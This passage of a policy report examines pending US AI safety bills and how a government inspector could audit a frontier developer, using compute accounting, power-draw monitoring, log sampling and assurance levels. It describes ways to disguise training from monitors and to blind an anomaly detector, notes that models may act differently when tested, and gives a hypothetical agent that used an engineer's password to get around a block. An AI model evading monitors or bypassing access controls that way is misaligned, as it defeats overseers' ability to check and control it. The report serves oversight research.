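Under section 8 of the bill, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal deployment of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A catastrophe means more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, renewable if the Secretary makes a new finding. Disobeying an order could cost $10 million a day, and doing so wilfully could bring up to ten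 years in prison.

This emergency power is much stronger than the power British fire officers had in 1956, but officials need evidence to use it. A verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must tell the Secretary within 72 hours. Developers in the two lower tiers have no verifier, although emergency orders can also apply to them. One of them could train a dangerous model without the Secretary learning enough to justify an order.

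The bill would also stop states from imposing new duties on developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits, and incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. The bill would also expressly override any state requirement to give access to a model, its weights, training data or source code for an outside assessment. States therefore could not create their own AI inspectorates for catastrophic risks, even though the bill would not create a federal one.

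Trahan has since changed her mind about the override. On 19 November she released an outline, but not the full text, of a new version that would keep stricter state laws in force, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The new version would also require audits of work in which AI systems help build their successors. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and that Trahan might go ahead without him.

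### Other bills in Congress

The American AI Security Act, a bill from New Jersey Democrat Josh Gottheimer, would require developers to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to a powerful model before releasing or substantially changing it, along with information about its training and safety tests. The NSA would have 30 days, extendable once by another 30, to check whether the model could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons.

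A developer would generally have to follow the NSA's recommendations before releasing the model. But if the NSA missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. An agency with too few testers might therefore let a model through because it ran out of time. New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public* describes the access as "full". The NSA's review, like any review just before release, would not prevent accidents during testing.

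The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a U.S. Senate bill by Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal, would give the Energy Department the widest access to models. Developers would have to hand over code, training data and model weights on request, and could not release an advanced system without complying. The fine would be at least $1 million a day, according to Congress Docket, a site that summarises bills. Officials could learn a great deal without visiting the companies, though testing models on the companies' own machines would be safer than collecting copies of their weights.

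Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to go further and prohibit the most capable systems. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of their bill, defines superintelligence to include systems that match or exceed human abilities across a broad range of tasks. The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator had set up rules and a process for reviewing models. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders' office, adds that the bill would direct the US to seek international agreements. A ban on development would need stronger inspection than a rule on release, since a company could break the ban without releasing a model.

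An earlier Sanders bill, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), would stop the construction of new data centres until Congress passed safeguards on AI. LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* explains that the Energy Department could issue subpoenas and conduct inspections to enforce the bill. The department would have to publish reports on matters such as electricity, water, noise and wages, so an inspector could find out how much power a building used without learning what its computers were training.

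The AI Kill Switch Act, sponsored by Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after an incident. Companies would have to remain able to shut their systems down. The sponsors introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, which began in a test that used an unreleased model, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). However, the bill excludes incidents during structured testing and covers only systems offered to others.

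Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill. Evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only if it persuaded a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The draft would also override some state laws. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill before Congress, and Anthropic said it would rewrite the wording on state laws, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Requiring a court's approval protects companies well against arbitrary orders, but officials would have to prove their case without first being able to inspect the model.

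Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators were working on another draft in September. The draft would create a duty of care for AI firms and let the federal government block unsafe models.

| Proposal | Main power before harm occurs | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Assessment by licensed private verifiers | In House committees; Trahan is rewriting it |
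| American AI Security Act | NSA review before release | Introduced 10 November; in House committees |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938) | Energy Department testing, with access to weights | Sent to the Senate Commerce Committee in September 2025; not passed |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Ban, pause and model review by a new regulator | Introduced in September; not passed |
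| AI Data Center Moratorium Act (S. 4214) | Energy Department inspection of data centres | Sent to the Senate Commerce Committee in March; not passed |
| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | Companies must be able to shut systems down | In the House Homeland Security Committee |
| Anthropic's draft | Evaluation by unlicensed private bodies | Leaked in October; Anthropic promised changes |

Bills that have not passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. According to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026), Obernolte was still hoping in September for a November hearing on the FRONTIER Act. Democrats will control both chambers in the next Congress, but President Trump can veto what they pass. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) finds bipartisan interest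 in safety rules but warns that divided government makes their timing uncertain.

### Private verifiers or state inspectors

Supporters of licensed verifiers argue that private specialists know more about AI than the government does and can adapt their methods as the technology changes. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, adds that verifiers would compete, while the Commerce Department would set the licensing criteria and step in only when a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Fathom, the nonprofit that developed the idea, also backs the FRONTIER Act and takes no donations from corporations, including AI developers.

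Gottheimer replies that outside testers can help developers but lack the staff and security clearances to replace a government review. Clearances matter more for testing whether a model can help design a weapon, which may require classified knowledge, than for finding out whether a company ignores warnings from its own monitoring systems.

The number of companies also affects the choice between private assessors and a government team. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that a similar framework would require building an industry of private assessors from nothing. It suggests that a government team could be faster and more independent, since there are only about five frontier developers. A private market makes more sense for factory boilers, where thousands of owners need a routine examination.

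*National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, from the opinion newsletter Amuse on X, warns of a bottleneck if only a few verifiers qualify. Delays would hurt new developers more than established ones, although the FRONTIER Act would require only very large companies to have a verifier. It also cites a Washington Examiner report that OpenAI's lobbyists support parts of the bill. A company's support does not make a rule weak, but developers have an interest in hiring their own examiners.

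Under the bill, developers would choose their verifiers, as the plants in Gujarat chose their auditors before the experiment. The government would have to revoke the licence of a verifier whose approved models proved unsafe, unless the verifier had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer ignored. This would give verifiers a reason to be strict, but a developer could still look for the most lenient one.

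The bill also protects verifiers from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe. Victims could sue only for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, which they would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. Unlike a boiler insurer, a verifier would mainly risk losing its licence. Without some protection, though, few organisations might accept the work, because one catastrophe could bankrupt them.

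The government could instead assign and pay the verifiers, as the researchers did with the auditors in Gujarat. The Commerce Department would already collect fees from developers to run its register, so it could collect the money for verifiers the same way. The bill lets the department order a new assessment to reproduce earlier findings, but does not require a different verifier to do it. Even with private verifiers, the department would need some experts of its own to decide when a second opinion was necessary.

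State inspectors would have the advantage of answering to the public, but the government would have to hire them first, and the EU's AI Office has struggled to hire staff. Private verification would also take time. The department would have 180 days to write licensing rules, and developers would have up to a year to hire a verifier after the first suitable one got its licence. If Congress passed the bill in early 2027, companies might not have to hire a verifier until the second half of 2028.

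### The fear of political retaliation

A government that can examine a company or block its products can use that power to punish it. Londoño (2026) argues in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI* that an agency with power over releases would probably be used against companies that politicians dislike. Londoño, who writes for the libertarian Cato Institute, thinks the danger is greater for AI than for drugs because AI models produce speech.

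His main example is the export ban on Anthropic's models in June. Anthropic said officials had helped test the model and had assured the company that it was safe. The government then justified the ban with verbal evidence and no expert report. Developers had not known that officials might use export controls this way.

The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company sought assurances that the military would not use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. In August 2026 a federal court in California ruled that one such designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. The next month an appeals court upheld another designation, made under a different law, by two votes to one, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The majority accepted that Anthropic's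 ability to influence its models was a security risk.

Neither episode involved an inspection power. Officials used laws written for other purposes, so refusing to create AI inspectors would not have protected Anthropic. Londoño dislikes compulsory approval before release, but thinks the White House's informal version is worse in some ways. He wants Congress to set limits in law, with published reasons, a chance for outsiders to criticise them, and a right of appeal. Bullock, a lawyer who writes on AI policy, also thinks legislation is the remedy for improvised federal action that gives a company no fair hearing.

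The FRONTIER Act has several safeguards of this kind. The Secretary of Commerce would have to publish a written factual basis for any final order, with secrets removed. The company could ask for a hearing, see the information behind the order and make the Secretary justify it. Congress would receive every order within three days. Section 8 would be the only lawful way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. An official could still cite a different reason, as the Pentagon did.

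These protections are weakest for provisional orders. The Secretary could issue one without warning if the danger seemed too urgent to wait, and courts could not review it until a final order followed, except on constitutional grounds. The Secretary could also choose the hearing officer. A company could lose its lead over a competitor because of a provisional order, even if the Secretary later dropped it.

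The bill has fewer safeguards against harassment by inspection. The Under Secretary could order any number of extra assessments, as long as he judged them necessary for one of the listed purposes. A neutral plan of the kind the Supreme Court wanted in *Barlow's* would make it harder to single out one company. The Secretary would appoint the Under Secretary, who would have no fixed term, so an administration could replace an official who objected to examining a company or to leaving it alone.

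## A worked inspection of an AI company, from training to deployment

In this hypothetical example, a company with 100,000 AI chips trains a frontier model from January to March. In April it starts using the model for its own software work and research, and in July it releases the model to the public. A government inspector may enter the company's offices and data centres, read its records, question its staff and test its models. If she finds a fault, she may order the company to fix it or to stop. No existing law gives one inspector all of these powers over an AI company.

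She has five ways of examining the company:

| Method | What she can learn | What she can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Visiting the offices | Who can stop a training run or a release, and whether staff know the rules | Anything on a computer that nobody opens for her |
| Visiting a data centre | How many chips there are, and how well guarded they are | What the chips are computing |
| Querying a model | How the model answers her questions | Abilities that her questions do not bring out |
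| Examining the weights | How the model works inside, and what it can do after retraining | How people use the model |
| Reading logs and interviewing staff | What the model and the company did | Events that nobody recorded or that staff conceal |

### Before training

In December the model does not exist, but the company has a budget of computing power, a list of training data, a schedule of safety tests and a plan for protecting the weights. A law that covered only finished models would give the inspector nothing to examine. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that rules should cover large developers instead of particular models or uses, which would allow her to visit now.

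The inspector needs to read documents and interview staff more than she needs technical access. She reads the test schedule and asks who has the authority to stop the run, then checks that this person knows they have it. Suppose she finds that the company plans no tests for dangerous abilities until training ends, and that 400 employees will be able to copy the weights although only 30 need to. Both faults are easy to fix in December. She could serve something like a British improvement notice, with a deadline before the run begins.

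### During the run: what a hall of chips shows

In February she visits the data centre and sees long rows of near-identical cabinets. The company can use the same chips to train a model and to answer customers' questions. The model is only numbers spread across the memory of thousands of chips, so a dangerous model looks the same as a harmless one. She does learn about the locks, the guards and the number of chips.

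The number of chips limits how much computing the company can have done. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes "compute accounting", in which an inspector adds up the computing that the company has declared and she has verified, then compares the total with what the chips could have done. Suppose each chip can perform 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second and manages 40% of that in practice. Over 90 days, 100,000 chips would perform about 3.1 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations. If the company declares 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> for the training run and 0.8 × 10<sup>26</sup> for serving customers, about 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations are unaccounted for. That is about three times the level at which the EU presumes that a model carries systemic risk.

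The gap may have an innocent explanation. Chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory, so a run that a company declares as 10<sup>25</sup> operations might have taken 1.5 × 10<sup>25</sup>. In this example, repeating about 16% of the run's operations would account for the whole gap. The inspector could check this by having the company re-run a few randomly chosen stretches of the training and counting the operations.

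She also has to decide whose figures to trust. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found that EU, American and British policies all relied on computing totals that companies reported, with no independent technical way to check them. Nvidia's H100 chips already count their own operations, but the company running the chips can access the counters through the chips' built-in software. Ansari rates physical inspection, cloud companies' billing records and rough power monitoring as usable now, but tamper-resistant meters on the chips as still needing research. Billing records are especially helpful because another company keeps them, but they leave out any chips the developer owns.

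### Measuring power from outside

An inspector can use a power meter without relying on the company's software. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the supply cables of a single Nvidia chip. Using only the current, they could tell training from inference (the ordinary use of a finished model) and from non-AI work with 97% accuracy. They then disguised training as inference in four ways. Their detector caught three of the disguises at least 99% of the time. It caught the fourth only 48% to 88% of the time, until they added a check for the brief dip in power when a model updates its weights. The disguises also slowed training by 28% to 69%.

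Because nobody can anticipate every disguise, Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded a chip doing permitted work and built a monitor to flag anything that looked different. The monitor caught all 188 bursts of training hidden among ordinary inference, usually within about three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. But its reliability depended on the recording containing only permitted work. When Kimpson added 18 five-second snippets of training to the 340 snippets of permitted work used to set the alarm's threshold, the monitor completely missed one hidden run and gave no sign that anything was wrong. It still caught undisguised training, so a test using that would not have exposed the problem. An inspector would therefore have to control what the chip was doing during the recording.

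Both experiments used one chip, and this company has 100,000. A single meter on the building's power supply would be more practical. In large training runs, thousands of chips alternate between calculating and exchanging results about once a second, which makes the building's power use pulse. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated such a meter and detected at least 96% of undisguised runs within five minutes. Over a day, they detected at least 87% of runs that used the best disguise they found. In small-scale training, that disguise required roughly two to four times as much computing to get the same result. Other work with a similar rhythm can trigger a false detection, and they have not tested the method on a real data centre.

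Inspectors can learn much less from power readings about how much computing took place. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026), by the same three researchers, measured this on Nvidia's older A100 chips. In the worst case, the readings could not rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the chip's declared capacity. (The figure can exceed 100% because hidden work may use a faster number format.) The tightest extra checks, which included re-running the declared work, cut this to 5.9%. If that figure held for the hypothetical data centre, it would still leave room for about 4.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> hidden operations in 90 days, more than four times the EU's level.

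The company could also train a second model somewhere else. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) separates checking declared computing from finding undeclared computing, and proposes six largely independent methods. Three rely on technology: security features in chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors such as power meters. Much of this technology does not exist yet or has not faced serious attempts to defeat it. The other three are whistleblower schemes, staff interviews and intelligence work. They need no new equipment, but their success depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are.

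Even with perfect accounting, the inspector would not know what the model is learning. To find out, she needs a checkpoint, a copy of the weights that the company saves during training. Suppose she queries one from mid-February and finds that the model can already break into well-defended networks, which the company had not expected before the end of the run. She could order stronger protection for the weights and a pause in training until it is in place. The company could restart from the checkpoint, but at $2 per chip-hour the idle chips would cost it $4.8 million a day, so she would need good evidence for the order.

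### Internal deployment

In April the company's staff start using the model as an agent that writes code and runs experiments. The inspector can now examine its permissions, the logs of its actions and the system that monitors it. She needs to access the live system and talk to engineers without their managers in the room.

The inspector should examine more than the version the company plans to sell. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls the failure to do so "portfolio blindness". A developer keeps many versions of a model, and its internal tools may have wider permissions than the public product. An auditor could correctly find that the flagship product is safe and still miss the company's most dangerous system.

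Suppose the inspector finds in the logs that an agent used an engineer's password to get around a block. The monitoring system raised an alarm, but nobody read it. She could order the company to withdraw the agent's access to passwords and require a person to approve certain actions. If she found hundreds of unread alarms, she could suspend internal use until the company had enough staff to read them.

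### How many records to read

The agents might produce ten million records a month, far too many to read. If a share *p* of the records show a breach and the inspector reads *n* of them at random, her chance of finding at least one breach is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. If 1% of the records show a breach, she has about a 95% chance of finding at least one by reading 300. At 0.1%, her chance falls to about 26%, even though that rate would mean 10,000 breaches a month. She would have to read about 3,000 records for a 95% chance.

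This calculation assumes that she draws from a complete list, that every record is equally likely to be chosen, that the sample is a tiny part of the whole, and that she recognises every breach she reads. If she recognises only half of them, the 95% falls to 78%. If the company leaves a system off the list, she cannot find a breach there, however many records she reads. She should therefore check the list before sampling from it, for example by comparing it with the accounts that can run the model.

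Random sampling is impractical for finding very rare events. Anthropic found four serious break-ins when it searched its own records, and its widest search covered 481 million records. If four such records were among 481 million, an inspector would need to read about 250 million, chosen at random, for a 95% chance of finding at least one. Only software can search that many. The inspector can test the software by planting harmless fake breaches and counting how many it finds, and by reading a random sample of the records it did not flag.

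### Release and operation

By June the company has a finished model, a set of filters to block dangerous requests, and a file of test results. What the inspector can learn from the model depends on her access. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, distinguish three levels:

- With black-box access, she can send questions and read the answers, perhaps with the filters off or on a version that never refuses.
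- With grey-box access, she can also see some of the model's internal workings, such as the probability it gave to each possible next word.
- With white-box access, she can examine everything, including the weights, and can retrain the model to see what a thief could make it do.

Charnock and colleagues would use black-box access for minor updates and low-risk models, and white-box access when a model is much more capable than earlier ones or when the decision to release it depends on the result. EU officials can already demand a model's weights. Short evaluations leave little time to repeat a test that goes wrong, and in 2025 two outside groups, one of them Britain's AI Security Institute, had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Models may also behave differently during a test than in ordinary use.

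The inspector might find that the filters fail when someone splits a dangerous request into several innocent ones, or that the company reported only its best test results. She could delay the release until the company fixes the filters. If the company plans to publish the weights, this is her last chance to act. She should also check that the company releases the model she tested, by comparing statistical patterns in the two models' answers.

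Suppose that in September, after the July release, the company lets the model read and send customers' email without changing its weights. The June tests no longer describe the product people are using. Brundage and colleagues call this "configuration drift", and note that a looser filter or a new tool can materially change the risk even when the model stays the same. To catch it, the inspector needs an automatic feed of product changes and incident reports. She could order the company to switch off the email feature or return to the previous version.

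### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to help readers judge how much confidence to place in a clean report. Each level indicates what the auditors could have found and what they had to take on trust. The researchers stress that their cost estimates are very uncertain.

| Level | Length and rough cost | What auditors could find | What they could miss | When feasible (January 2026 estimate) |
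|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Glaring faults in one system | Anything the company conceals | Already |
| 2: moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Careless practice and selective reporting in the areas they sample | Faults elsewhere, and secret training runs | Early to mid-2026 |
| 3: high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Most concealment, and large undisclosed training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring equipment | Not yet; possibly early 2027 |
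| 4: very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Deliberate deception, including quite small secret runs | Entirely new ways of cheating | Not yet; possibly late 2027 |

The dates for the top two levels depended on large investments beginning soon. Level 4 would include unannounced inspections, several audit teams working independently, and taking sample chips apart to look for tampering. It is meant to satisfy even a rival government that expects the company to cheat. METR's 11-week study as an embedded evaluator at Anthropic was closest to level 2 in length.

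A level 2 audit assumes that the areas it samples are typical of the whole company and that nobody is actively deceiving the auditors. The hypothetical inspector can rely a little less on the company's honesty, since she can arrive without warning and the company could face a penalty for lying to her. But her powers do not give her the tamper-proof records and chip meters that levels 3 and 4 require, so she could report finding no secret training run but could not rule one out.

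### Occasional visits or continuing supervision

So far the inspector has arrived at each important moment, which would require knowing in advance when those moments would come. Suppose instead that she visits on one random day in each half of the year. She would have about a 12% chance of visiting during a fault that lasts three weeks, though she might find traces of it in the logs later. At the pace of 2026, a leading company would also release three or four frontier models in each half-year.

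Wills, in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, proposes ongoing supervision, modelled on how governments oversee banks. The law would ban companies from activities such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power unless they submitted to supervision. Supervisors would receive regular reports, read internal documents, sit in on meetings and interview employees at any level. They would have wide discretion over how to respond. They might start with informal advice, then require changes or delay a release, and in extreme cases revoke a licence.

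Supervisors assigned to one company can learn what is normal there and notice when it changes. They could also learn about a model's new abilities and internal uses before the public does. Like resident inspectors at nuclear plants, they would know the staff and the site, but they could do much of the work remotely. In 2014 the US Federal Reserve assigned a team of 15 to 20 people to each of the eight largest banking groups. Supervising five frontier developers at that level would take 75 to 100 people.

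Ongoing supervision did not prevent the American bank failures of 2023. *Experts Everywhere* (A Plebe's Site, 2026), a blog post attacking a similar proposal by two Wharton business school professors, says the regulators of several failed banks were too incompetent, lazy or complacent to notice a basic mismatch between the banks' short-term debts and long-term loans. Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors, by contrast, had found problems but had not forced the bank to act in time. It had 31 unresolved supervisory findings when it collapsed, about three times as many as similar banks. AI supervisors would therefore need deadlines for escalating problems as well as the power to find them.

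Wills acknowledges that discretion also has drawbacks for companies. Supervisors may make arbitrary decisions, and a company may not know in advance what will satisfy them. Capture is also a risk, because companies can offer supervisors much better-paid jobs. Bank regulators rotate their examiners, as the NRC does, and also examine the same subject at several banks at once. In the full paper, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, Wills argues that governments should use supervision only where no other approach can achieve the goal, and that frontier AI meets this test.

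Different parts of a company need to be inspected on different timetables. Brundage and colleagues suggest examining slow-moving things, such as management and safety culture, once or twice a year. New training runs, releases and serious incidents would each trigger a review, and software would monitor the product's settings continuously. An audit's conclusion would lapse automatically once the company changed something the conclusion depended on. This is the best available answer to the objection that models change within weeks, although nobody has agreed on how large a change should count. If every small update triggered a new review, inspectors would soon fall behind.

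### Theft, trade secrets and scarce experts

Giving inspectors access could make a model easier to steal. A Plebe's Site argues that the US government cannot protect AI secrets from Chinese spies or from its own leakers. The simplest response is to have inspectors test the model on the company's machines, so the weights stay where they are. Charnock and colleagues add safeguards that other industries already use, such as accounts that expire automatically, access only to what each person needs, escorts, and rooms where visitors can read documents but not take them away. These measures reduce the risk, but a hacker could still steal an inspector's login.

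Secure hardware might eventually let inspectors test a model on the company's premises without seeing its weights or revealing their questions to the company. Anthropic and the AI Security Institute have tried this, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use. Ansari noted in April 2026 that the secure mode on Nvidia's chips did not yet work across several chips at once, which a frontier model requires.

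Trade secrets are harder to protect than weights because inspectors remember what they see. Someone who examines three rival developers will learn which methods work. Even grey-box access can reveal a model's size and design. Companies negotiating a merger often give a "clean team" access to confidential data and keep its members out of any decision where they could misuse it. An inspectorate could similarly assign different people to rival companies and make them wait before taking a job in the industry. It could also examine training methods only if they bore on a specific fault, since these methods are among a developer's most valuable secrets and an inspector can learn a good deal about a model's safety without them.

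The shortage of experts is probably the most serious objection. Wills suggests that a government can attract some of them by offering public service and real authority over decisions, even if it pays less. The EU's AI Office has struggled to hire this way. *Adapting Financial Regulation's Institutional Model for Frontier AI* proposes an industry-funded body that could pay market wages and borrow safety researchers from the developers to help write its rules. The paper concedes that the industry might capture such a body, but argues that companies already influence policy through private lobbying. It would be safer to have borrowed researchers write technical standards than judge the employer they will return to.

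Even a strong power can become a formality if the regulator doesn't have enough experts. The Institute for Security and Technology warned that a proposed American rule requiring government evaluation before release would be only as strong as the agency's ability to keep up with every new model.
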